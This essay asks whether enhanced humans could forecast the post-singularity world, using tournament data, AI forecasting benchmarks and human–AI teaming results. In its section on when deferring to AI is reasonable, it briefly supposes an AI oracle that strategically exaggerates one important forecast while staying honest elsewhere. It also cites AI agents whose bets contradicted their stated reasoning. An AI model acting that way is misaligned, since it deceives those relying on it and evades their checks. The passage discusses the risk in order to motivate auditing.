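To extrapolate from these results, suppose that accuracy rises in a straight line with intelligence. Suppose also that raising someone's intelligence would make them as accurate as people who already have that intelligence. Then

gain in accuracy = correlation × gain in intelligence,

with both gains measured in standard deviations.

A gain of three standard deviations in intelligence would raise an average person to a level that about one person in 740 reaches. At the tournament's correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and accuracy, that gain would improve accuracy by 0.69 of a standard deviation. The volunteers' raw Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.10, inferred from a significance test that Mellers and colleagues report. The average volunteer's score would therefore fall from 0.30 to about 0.23. A gain of one standard deviation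 in intelligence would lower it to 0.28, and a gain of two would lower it to 0.25.

This is a small gain from an enormous change in a person, but other research suggests a much larger gain. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues gave 20 measures of reasoning and numeracy to 170 people recruited on Facebook for *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024). Each person then forecast 15 quantities from economics, politics and entertainment. Test scores correlated with accuracy at 0.71, and at about 0.67 in a second study with 1,194 people and 36 questions.

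The next table shows where an initially average forecaster would rank in the original group, assuming accuracy follows a bell curve. The first column of results uses a correlation of 0.10, which Mellers and colleagues found for Raven's matrices on the last 50 questions of their tournament.

| Gain in intelligence | Correlation 0.10 | Correlation 0.23 | Correlation 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 54th percentile | 59th percentile | 75th percentile |
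| 2 standard deviations | 58th percentile | 68th percentile | 91st percentile |
| 3 standard deviations | 62nd percentile | 75th percentile | 98th percentile |

An extra three standard deviations of intelligence would make someone slightly better at forecasting than their peers if the lower correlation between intelligence and forecasting skill is right, or one of the best forecasters in a group of fifty if the higher one is.

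Some of the gap between 0.23 and 0.67 comes from measurement. Twelve puzzles measure intelligence imprecisely, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which here were 0.71 and 0.88, and raises it from 0.23 to 0.29. The volunteers were also a select group, and a correlation usually shrinks when everyone in the sample is fairly clever, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

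The larger figure probably overstates the effect of intelligence, however, because some of the 20 measures are close to forecasting tasks. In one, people extend a series of numbers over time. Another tests how well they revise probabilities when given new evidence. Two very informative ones measure "denominator neglect", the tendency to prefer nine winning tickets out of a hundred to one out of ten. People could learn to avoid that mistake in an afternoon without becoming more intelligent.

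Several of the same researchers later developed a one-hour test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasting accuracy. According to a commentary on it in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, forecasting requires skill at extending patterns and reasoning about probabilities, as well as fluid intelligence and skill with numbers.

The kind of question matters too. Participants in Merkle and colleagues' studies forecast future values of known series, where a good sense of how much such numbers usually move helps a lot. Whether humans will own most of the world's wealth in 2065 seems more like the tournament's political questions, though much harder to answer, and that is a reason to take the lower correlations seriously.

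### Where the straight line may bend

The extrapolation also assumes that intelligence causes accuracy. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) could test the effects of training and teamwork directly by assigning forecasters to them at random, but nobody can assign intelligence that way. Intelligent volunteers may have predicted better partly because they enjoyed the task more and worked harder at it. In the model of Mellers and colleagues, about a third of the effect of intelligence came through more frequent updating. A drug or implant that improved someone's reasoning without making them more interested in foreign politics might not produce that part of the effect.

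Greater intelligence would not produce knowledge either. Scores on Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with political knowledge in this group (0.05 in one year and 0.08 in the other). A newly enhanced person would still need to read a lot, although they might read faster.

Once people have had enough practice, it may matter more than their intelligence. Some psychologists believe that above a moderately high level, further intelligence adds little to expertise, while others think the best experts have exceptional minds. In the tournament, the correlation between Raven's matrices scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. If that decline is typical, enhancement mostly gives people a head start. That could still matter a great deal after a singularity if the world kept changing too quickly for anyone to get past the beginner stage.

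The most serious problem is that the extrapolation goes beyond the observed range. A volunteer one and a half standard deviations above the group's average on Raven's matrices would have had to score above the test's maximum of 12. The test therefore could not have distinguished the people described in the table's two lower rows from its best scorers. The larger battery has a similar weakness. Merkle and colleagues found that their tests generally gave more information about people of low ability than about those of high ability, and they scored anyone who beat the first sample's highest score as having equalled it.

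Beyond that range the line could flatten, because much of the difference between weak and decent forecasters may come from avoidable mistakes, and there is nothing more to gain from that source once those mistakes are gone. The line could also get steeper if some useful ways of thinking become possible only above a certain level of intelligence. The data don't show which is more likely, and they all come from a world in which the people shaping events were about as intelligent as the people forecasting them.

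### How much room there is above the best

The tournament's best forecasters did much better than average without any enhancement. At the end of the first year, the project put the top 2% into elite teams. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) uses these "superforecasters" to argue that prediction can still improve a great deal. They scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other forecasters (lower is better), and reached 0.07 by the end of the second. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

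The threefold longer view is the closest thing in this research to a measured gain in forecast horizon, but it extends only to 300 days, far short of the decades in question. The first-year gap of 0.12 is larger than the 0.07 that the earlier extrapolation gave for three standard deviations of intelligence. However, the project had picked these people for their accuracy, so some of that gap was luck. Luck alone can't explain their improvement in the second year, but by then they also had unusually good teammates.

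Sotala describes how one of them, Bill Flack, approached the question of whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Polonium decays quickly, so Flack first checked whether a laboratory could still detect it after so many years. He then listed the ways it might have got there. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies could have poisoned him, or somebody could have contaminated the body afterwards to incriminate Israel. Each additional route made a positive result more likely, as did the fact that two European teams were testing and only one had to find polonium.

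An enhanced mind could run more complex mental simulations. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, and he suspected that working memory sets this limit. In one of his cases, a professor used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to capitalism. Less expert people could name only two of the three factors and relied mostly on their political views. The professor expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, though, because he had not considered that the government might be reluctant to close unproductive plants. Sotala reasons that a mind with more working memory could consider such a factor alongside the others, and could correct its model when events differed from its predictions.

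His essay is about AI, which could run several lines of investigation at once and share the results between them. Only part of the argument applies to enhanced people. Someone with twice the working memory might be able to consider six causes together instead of three, but would still have to read one report at a time.

Sotala also sees no reason why the returns to intelligence should run out at the limits of human biology. The width of the birth canal and the energy that brains consume limit human intelligence, and neither is related to how predictable the world is. He finds no sign of a plateau within the human range. In a long-running study of gifted young Americans, 20% of the lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability earned doctorates, compared with 32% of the highest quarter. In the lower group, 0.4% gained tenure at one of the fifty leading American universities, compared with 3% in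 the higher group.

Those results are weaker evidence about foresight than they seem. Universities award a limited number of tenured posts, so a slight advantage over other candidates can decide who gets one. Being slightly cleverer than other forecasters does not make events in 2065 easier to predict.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues for diminishing returns. He says that errors build up as a forecaster looks further ahead, and that reducing the uncertainty in a model takes exponentially more computation. Beyond some distance, more computing power stops helping. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year of foresight takes ten times as much thinking as the year before. Someone who could think a thousand times as much would then see three years further.

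Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that humans are near them. Superforecasters often spread only a few hours a day across many questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people did. If they tripled their horizon with so little extra effort, the exponential growth in required effort was not yet limiting them. This is a good argument about the gap between ordinary forecasters and the best ones, but it provides much less evidence about the gap between the best ones and an enhanced person, since superforecasters may already have made the easy improvements.

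Some large gains in prediction have come from better theories rather than greater intelligence. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists understood the atmosphere well enough to know which signs mattered. Enhanced scientists might produce similar theories about economies or AI societies. Once published, those theories would help unenhanced forecasters too.

### Drugs, embryos and implants

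None of the methods available in 2026 comes close to giving anyone three standard deviations.

Stimulants are the only enhancement that a healthy adult could use tomorrow. Drugs such as methylphenidate and modafinil can help people stay awake and pay attention, but in healthy, rested people their effects on reasoning are small and inconsistent. If a pill raised intelligence by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a generous assumption, a correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and accuracy implies that the average volunteer's Brier score would improve by about 0.005. A pill might help a forecaster more by enabling them to work longer, since accuracy was strongly correlated with updating and time spent deliberating.

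Embryo selection works on the next generation. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation have several embryos tested, and a computer adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is roughly

gain = i × r × s,

where i is how far the best of the batch lies above its average in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the genetic score and the actual differences between siblings, and s is the spread of IQ among siblings. With ten embryos, i is about 1.54. If s is 11 points, then r = 0.2 gives a gain of about 3 points and r = 0.4 gives about 7. With five embryos, i falls to 1.16 and the range is 3 to 5 points. Not every chosen embryo leads to a birth, so real gains would be somewhat smaller.

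The dispute over embryo selection is largely about r. Genetic scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people, partly because unrelated people also grow up in different families. They predict even less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original research. Companies that sell the screening have an incentive to quote the higher figures, and no selected child is old enough yet for the results to settle the dispute. Even a gain of 7 IQ points is less than half a standard deviation. By the earlier reasoning, it would move an average forecaster to the 54th percentile if intelligence and forecasting skill correlate at 0.23, or to the 62nd if they correlate at 0.67.

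Gene editing could in principle go further, because it doesn't depend on which variants the parents have. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, targeting a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects, and researchers often can't tell which variant in a stretch of DNA causes the effect. An editor would need to make many correct changes in the same embryo without causing damage elsewhere. Estimates of very large gains assume that the small effects add up far outside the range found in living people, the same assumption that makes the forecasting extrapolation shaky.

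Brain-computer interfaces have let paralysed patients move a cursor, type and produce speech from brain activity. These implants restore a connection between the patient's thoughts and the outside world, but they have not been shown to improve a healthy person's reasoning, and surgeons have little justification for operating on healthy people to test whether they could. A faster connection might also do little for forecasting, because typing speed rarely limits forecasters. The tournament's volunteers made an average of only 1.58 forecasts per question.

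### Old enough to forecast

If parents choose an embryo in October 2026, the child will be born in the summer of 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. In the earlier example, where the singularity comes in 2040, that child would be about 12 in 2039, too young to be the enhanced forecaster of that year, but could be the enhanced forecaster of 2060, at 32 or 33. Gene-edited children would come later, since nobody yet knows which edits to make, and a second round of selection would add another generation.

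Biological enhancement can matter only if the singularity comes late or unfolds slowly. If superhuman AI arrived by 2030, as Vinge once expected, embryos selected today would still be toddlers. A slow transition would give them time to grow up, but their advantage would be only a few IQ points.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that nanotechnology will connect brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and multiply their computing power millions of times. He equates this with the singularity and still expects it around 2045. If he is right, a person of any age could become an enhanced forecaster at about the time selected children finish school.

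His main evidence is the price of computing. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as it did in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. This makes it plausible that the virtual neurons would be affordable, but it doesn't show that a brain could use them. That depends on surgery, biology and an understanding of how brains represent ideas. Existing implants are evidence that brains and machines can exchange signals, but sharing a line of reasoning would require much more.

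People can adapt to change without foreseeing it, so Kurzweil's claim that they will enhance their cognition "quickly enough to adapt" does not show that they will foresee what comes next. Even a millionfold increase in computing power might not extend their foresight very much. If each extra year of foresight required ten times as much computing power as the last, a millionfold increase would add six years.

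## Forecasting in partnership with AI

People can already forecast with more computing power without a brain implant. Several companies sell AI systems that research a question about the future and answer it with a probability, often within minutes. Enhanced people in the decades after a singularity would presumably have much better systems. The humans might then add little to the forecasts, or even make them worse.

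### From a question to a probability

Developers build most AI forecasters around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They add software that takes the model through a research process much like a human forecaster's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one of the most accurate forecasting systems, made by the company Cassi AI. The software first splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and throws out whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts from this material, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

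The instructions to the model can be simple. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives its own bots the question, the rules for settling it, a summary of the news and the date. Before answering a yes-or-no question, a bot has to write down how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also reminds the bot that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions in 2026, but a bot that still followed it after a singularity might do badly.

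The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so developers usually collect several estimates. If five runs give 55%, 60%, 62%, 70% and 90%, the median (the middle value) is 62%, and it would still be 62% if the last run had given 99%.

Some developers then correct the result for the model's usual errors. LLMs often hedge, for instance by giving 70% to events that happen more often than that. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on one system, describes statistical corrections for biases in LLMs. A common correction, where p is the original probability, is

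corrected p = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

If *a* is greater than 1, the formula moves every probability away from 50%. With *a* = 1.5, the 62% becomes 68%. Developers pick the value of *a* that would have worked best on earlier questions, so the correction helps only as long as the model keeps making the same kind of mistake.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one of these systems, made by the company FutureSearch, how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subordinate AI agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. Its explanation cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the tight schedule of the project trying to end colds, people's reluctance to use a regular nasal spray against a mild illness, and the lack of good records of how many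 people catch them. It described the target as extraordinarily hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". A forecast for the decades after a singularity would have to cover what happens with that acceleration.

More elaborate research doesn't obviously produce better forecasts. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's bot tournament in spring 2026, runs several search services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. But eleven other bots in that tournament used the same model with different search set-ups, and Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* found that the differences in their performance were small enough to be noise.

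### Roughly level with the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores are adjusted for question difficulty, and perfect forecasts get 100% and uninformed guesses 50%.

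AI surpassed ordinary people at forecasting some time ago. A reader commenting on an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future*, noted that nearly all the leading models from six months before had beaten the public's median forecast when they could use tools.

By July 2026, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best AI entries, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

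Failing to find a difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equally good. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would by chance trail them by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, the figure is about 15%, so they could easily be a little less accurate than the superforecasters.

Each season, Metaculus has a team of professional forecasters with strong records (the "Pros") compete against a team of the best bots on the same new questions. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* by Ben Wilson (2026), a research engineer at Metaculus. Zero would mean equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

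| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then nearly caught up. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. The Pros had still not lost a season by the end of the summer, but nobody can tell a lead of 0.26 points from luck. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval extended 3.62 points either side of the average, over 99 questions. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing it to 0.26 points would take about

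99 × (3.62 / 0.26)² ≈ 19,000 questions.

The Pros still do well individually. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The spring results suggest that the two sides have different strengths. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on numerical questions, though there were only 21 of them, and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

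On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. His bot beat those of four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. Anyone with access to the leading language models can apparently build a first-rate forecaster at home.

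The Cup is a weaker test than the matches against the Pros, because its human entrants may not be the best in the world. It also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest. That rewards bots for answering every question early and updating around the clock, which people with jobs can't do. Since the Cup covers only four months, it provides no direct evidence about forecasts of 2065.

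### How a score can flatter an AI

Developers often test a new system on past events to avoid waiting months for results. These tests can leak the answers. A model may have learned the outcome from its training text, or its search software may find an article written afterwards. Even a page with an old date can reveal the outcome if its owner has updated it since.

Some advantages remain even when the model knows nothing about the outcome. FutureSearch acknowledges that a model with more recent training knows more about the news from just before the test period, so it can search more precisely. A comparison with people also favors the AI if the developer uses past results to correct the AI's probabilities but not the people's.

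ForecastBench avoids leaks by asking about the future, but it also gives entrants the current market price for its market questions, so a system could do well just by repeating the price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the August leaderboard, found that 442 entries scored worse than the price they were given. If all 527 forecasters on the leaderboard were only as good as the market, about 26 would still pass an ordinary 5% significance test by luck, so Dominus used a stricter test of whether each had beaten the price. None passed, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

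The most detailed criticism of the parity claim is Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but several of its points are sound. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although teamwork and updating are among their main methods. Since then, the institute has had to extrapolate how they would have done on questions they never saw. It acknowledges that these estimates get less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

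Good Judgment also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about well-recorded statistics. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do. However, its claim that Metaculus's Pros keep beating the bots "by a large margin" no longer holds after the two 2026 seasons.

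Rankings can mislead about people as well, when most of them hardly take part. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that only 54 entrants forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was still 33rd among those 54.

### What a person still adds

Top human forecasters already use AI. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an LLM can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's agent has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

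If the Pros also consult AI, Metaculus's contest between people and bots actually compares people using AI with AI alone, and the small gap between them is roughly what the people contribute.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested AI assistance for forecasters in a randomised experiment in 2024. One group could consult an LLM instructed to forecast like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same LLM instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that didn't offer forecasts. Both groups with the stronger model forecast more accurately than the control group. The researchers found no clear evidence that weaker forecasters benefited more than stronger ones. The participants answered only a few questions, though, and one unusual question strongly affected the comparison between the two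 assistants.

The experiment shows that an AI can help a person, but it doesn't show that the person helps the AI. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, covering experiments on many kinds of task, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. It also tended to hurt on decision-making tasks, which forecasting resembles, while results were better for creating things such as text. The losses probably occur because people often can't tell when to overrule an AI.

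Some simple algebra shows when a person's forecast is worth including. Suppose someone takes the average of a person's probability and an AI's. The squared error of that average is

(average of their two squared errors) − (difference between their forecasts)² / 4.

For given individual scores, averaging therefore helps more when the person's and the AI's forecasts differ more. The average has a better (lower) Brier score than the AI alone only if the person's score is higher than the AI's by less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. In the table, the two forecasts always differ by 30 percentage points, so averaging helps only if the person's score is less than 0.045 above the AI's.

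| | AI alone | Person alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.108 |
| Enhanced person | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.090 |
| Enhanced person, better AI | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.060 |

The ordinary person makes the AI's forecasts slightly worse. The enhanced person is three standard deviations more intelligent, which by the earlier extrapolation improves their score by about 0.035 on this scale, and they make the AI's forecasts better. But once the AI improves as well, the enhanced person worsens its forecasts by more than the ordinary person worsened those of the original AI.

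A person who forecasts worse than an AI can still help if their opinion gets little weight. In the table's first row, giving the ordinary person a sixth of the weight instead of half would lower the combined score to 0.0975, slightly better than the AI alone. *AIA Forecaster* reports a real case with the roles reversed. The AI did worse than the consensus on busy prediction markets, but combining the two gave better results than the consensus alone. In the last row of the table, however, the best weight for the person is below 3%.

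Too many weak forecasters can outweigh the good ones on a team. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. If enhanced people were much less accurate than the AIs of their time, giving each of them an equal say would have the same effect.

### The rise and fall of the chess centaur

In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments, to find out how people could use computers to do better than either could alone. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried a similar idea in a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. He had easily beaten Topalov without computers a few weeks earlier, but this match ended in a draw. The computers prevented the tactical mistakes that had given Kasparov much of his advantage.

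In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won it against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs knew when to trust each of their several chess programs and which lines to examine further. Their win became famous as evidence that a good partnership could beat both the best human and the best machine.

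In 2005, chess programs still misjudged some long-term plans, so a person could guide them away from bad positions. As the programs improved, they needed this guidance less, and during the 2010s human-computer teams lost any clear advantage over a strong program on good hardware. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, almost all top games now end in draws. A person can still choose openings and decide which lines the program should examine for longer, but a player who overrules the program will usually make a worse move.

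Human partners will probably stay useful for longer in forecasting than they did in chess. A chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a forecasting system has only what someone has written down or measured. A person who has just talked to a minister may know something that no website contains. Enhanced people would have a similar advantage in any part of the world the AIs couldn't observe, but that advantage would shrink as AIs got more sensors, robots and contacts of their own.

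People may also still be better than AIs at conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AIs did significantly worse on these questions. Experts at the institute thought AIs were still worse at them than top superforecasters, though improving. Planners need conditional forecasts more than any other kind, because they want to know what their own choices would change.

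The institute is testing this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure what that change causes, which they can't do with a real event such as an election.

Knowing when to ignore the crowd may be another human strength. Good Judgment cites a test by the Financial Times in which an AI only matched the market on American interest-rate decisions. According to the AI's explanation, its April 2026 forecast relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters held at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI at one point dropped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this is thin evidence of superior judgement, because a 92% forecast would have had a squared error of only 0.0064, and a forecaster who often says 100% will eventually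 be wrong and receive an error of 1.

### Tool, partner or oracle

Whether the partnership counts as human foresight depends on who decides the final probability. A person who uses AI as a tool asks it for facts, base rates or calculations, then makes the forecast. If the AI is a partner, each makes a forecast, and they argue about the results or combine them. A person who uses AI as an oracle adopts its probability.

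Suppose an enhanced woman in 2060 wants to know whether humans will own most of the world's wealth in 2065. If she uses AI as a tool, it might collect twenty years of ownership records for her. If she uses it as a partner, it might estimate a 30% chance when she estimates 60%, and they would then look for the reason they differ. If she uses it as an oracle, she would accept its 30% estimate and plan accordingly.

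The evidence from tournaments and chess suggests that as AI improves, people will move from using it as a tool towards relying on it as an oracle, because their contribution shrinks and eventually lowers accuracy. Deferring to AI is also cheaper and faster. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

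In one sense, people can foresee an era with good oracles by consulting them. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast foresees the rain, even if they know nothing about atmospheric physics. If the test of foresight is reliably beating a simple baseline, a person who adopts an oracle's probabilities does exactly as well as the oracle.

But then enhancement adds almost nothing to foresight, because an unenhanced person can read "30%" just as easily. If enhanced humans could foresee the post-singularity decades in this way, so could anyone with access to a good AI. An enhanced person could still follow the reasons better, see which plans the forecast affects and ask better questions. The advantage in asking questions might not last, though. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced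 models can already generate their own questions about the future.

### When deferring is reasonable

People can reasonably trust weather forecasts because meteorologists have made many that anyone could check the next day. A system that forecasts the decades after a singularity would also need a track record on similar questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A good record on elections and oil prices is therefore weak evidence that a system can forecast the effects of superintelligence.

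Telling the AI to expect faster progress doesn't solve this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI instructed this way gives higher estimates on every AI-related question without working out what faster progress would imply.

A track record on distant events also takes too long to build. If the singularity came in 2040, nobody could check a 25-year forecast made after it until at least 2065. By then, developers would have replaced the AIs of 2040 many times over, so any good record would belong to a different system. They could instead test a new AI on past events, but they would have to make sure it hadn't already learned the outcomes.

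The oracle also has to report what its evidence supports. The Brier score helps, because a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by being honest. If the real chance of an event is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and saying 90% gives a worse 0.25. But an AI trying to get people to act in a certain way could answer a thousand unimportant questions honestly and exaggerate by the same amount on one that mattered. This would worsen its average score by about 0.00004, which nobody would notice in its record.

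Reading the AI's explanation is some protection if the explanation reflects what the system does. Stair AI (2026) ran a contest in which 56 AI agents bet on 103 football matches at the World Cup, and 24% of the bets went against the outcome that the agent's own recorded reasoning favoured. This is weak evidence of a problem, because Stair AI sells software for auditing such agents and a bet against the favourite can make sense if the odds are good enough, but it does show that an auditor should compare an AI's stated probabilities with its actions.

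Comparing several oracles makes it harder for one of them to mislead people. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a small example of such a comparison. It publishes probabilities and reasons from the AI systems of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can see where they disagree.

Agreement is reassuring only if the systems could have made different mistakes. Many forecasting companies build on the same few language models, which learned from much of the same text. Suppose each of n systems has errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two systems' errors is r. As a share of one system's mean squared error, the error of their average is

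r + (1 − r) / n.

If the systems' errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, consulting three systems instead of one removes 13% of the error, and consulting a thousand removes 20%. With r = 0.2, three systems remove 53%. Someone relying on oracles in 2060 would therefore gain more from adding one system with a different design, different training data and an owner with different interests than from adding hundreds of copies of the leading one.

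## How faster change shortens the view ahead

Even a well-chosen set of oracles could not see as far ahead if the world changed faster. Forecasts go out of date because of events nobody allowed for, such as inventions, wars and bankruptcies. If ten times as many of these events happened each year, a forecast that would have lasted ten years would last about one.

Suppose a forecast stays useful through D years' worth of change at today's pace, and the world starts moving v times as fast. Then

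forecast horizon in years = D / v.

If change came at ten times today's pace, a forecaster who can now see ten years ahead would see one year ahead, and at a hundred times the pace, about five weeks. The IARPA tournament's superforecasters, who could see 300 days ahead, would see 30 days ahead at ten times the pace, which is less than the other forecasters manage now.

The rule is only approximate, and it applies to each quantity separately. Faster progress in chip design would reduce how far ahead anyone could forecast chip prices. It would hardly affect a forecast of how many people will be 30 in 2065, because they will all have been born by the end of 2035.

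### What faster thinking restores

If the enhanced woman of 2060 thinks ten times as fast as an ordinary person, in a world that changes ten times as fast, she has as much time to think about each development as her grandparents had. But to make forecasts, she also has to wait for experiments to finish, buildings to go up and statistics to come in.

Suppose an ordinary person needs a year to revise a picture of the economy, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for data. An enhanced person who thinks ten times faster would need 6.6 months, because she would still wait six months for data. If the world were changing ten times faster than before, she would end up five and a half years behind, measured at the old pace, while the ordinary person would end up ten years behind. Her enhancement nearly halves the lag, but even infinitely fast thinking could not bring it below five years.

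Some of the data would arrive sooner in a faster world. If firms grew and failed ten times as quickly, each year would bring ten times as many examples to learn from. But growing a crop, running a long drug trial or raising a child would still take as long as they do now.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". They imagine all the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test, and a Cuban missile crisis that lasts 31 hours. If every process sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people and institutions would not speed up by themselves, so a better comparison is the same century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

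Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that the Americans would have made a riskier decision if they had been given only 24 hours. Advisers who thought ten times as fast could fit ten days' worth of deliberation into that time, but a reconnaissance plane would still need hours to photograph the missile sites.

### How fast the world might move

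Kurzweil estimated in *The Six Epochs* that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By his count, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's pace, a thousand times more than the twentieth century achieved. The total is close to 20,000 years if the rate doubles at the start of each decade, and about 14,800 if it rises smoothly.

Either way, the world would change 64 times as fast in 2060 as in 2000. The woman asking in 2060 whether humans will own most of the world's wealth in 2065 would be asking about a date about 380 years of progress away, at the 2000 rate. But nobody has a good way to count years of progress across inventions as different as penicillin and the smartphone, so the figure is hard to check.

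Hanson worked with economic output, which is at least measurable for recent centuries. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted two million years of world output with three successive periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. His later blog post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, gives doubling times of roughly 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Farming economies therefore grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies about 67 times as fast as farming ones. Another 67- to 250-fold jump would produce an economy that doubles every three weeks to three months.

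Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the earliest output figures rest on estimates of prehistoric population. Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period of growth within a century. In 2000 he expected the new doubling time to be a matter of days, but in a later version of the argument, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected the economy to double "every few months or faster" after a transition sometime in the next few centuries.

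MacAskill and Moorhouse derive their tenfold acceleration from a model of research:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

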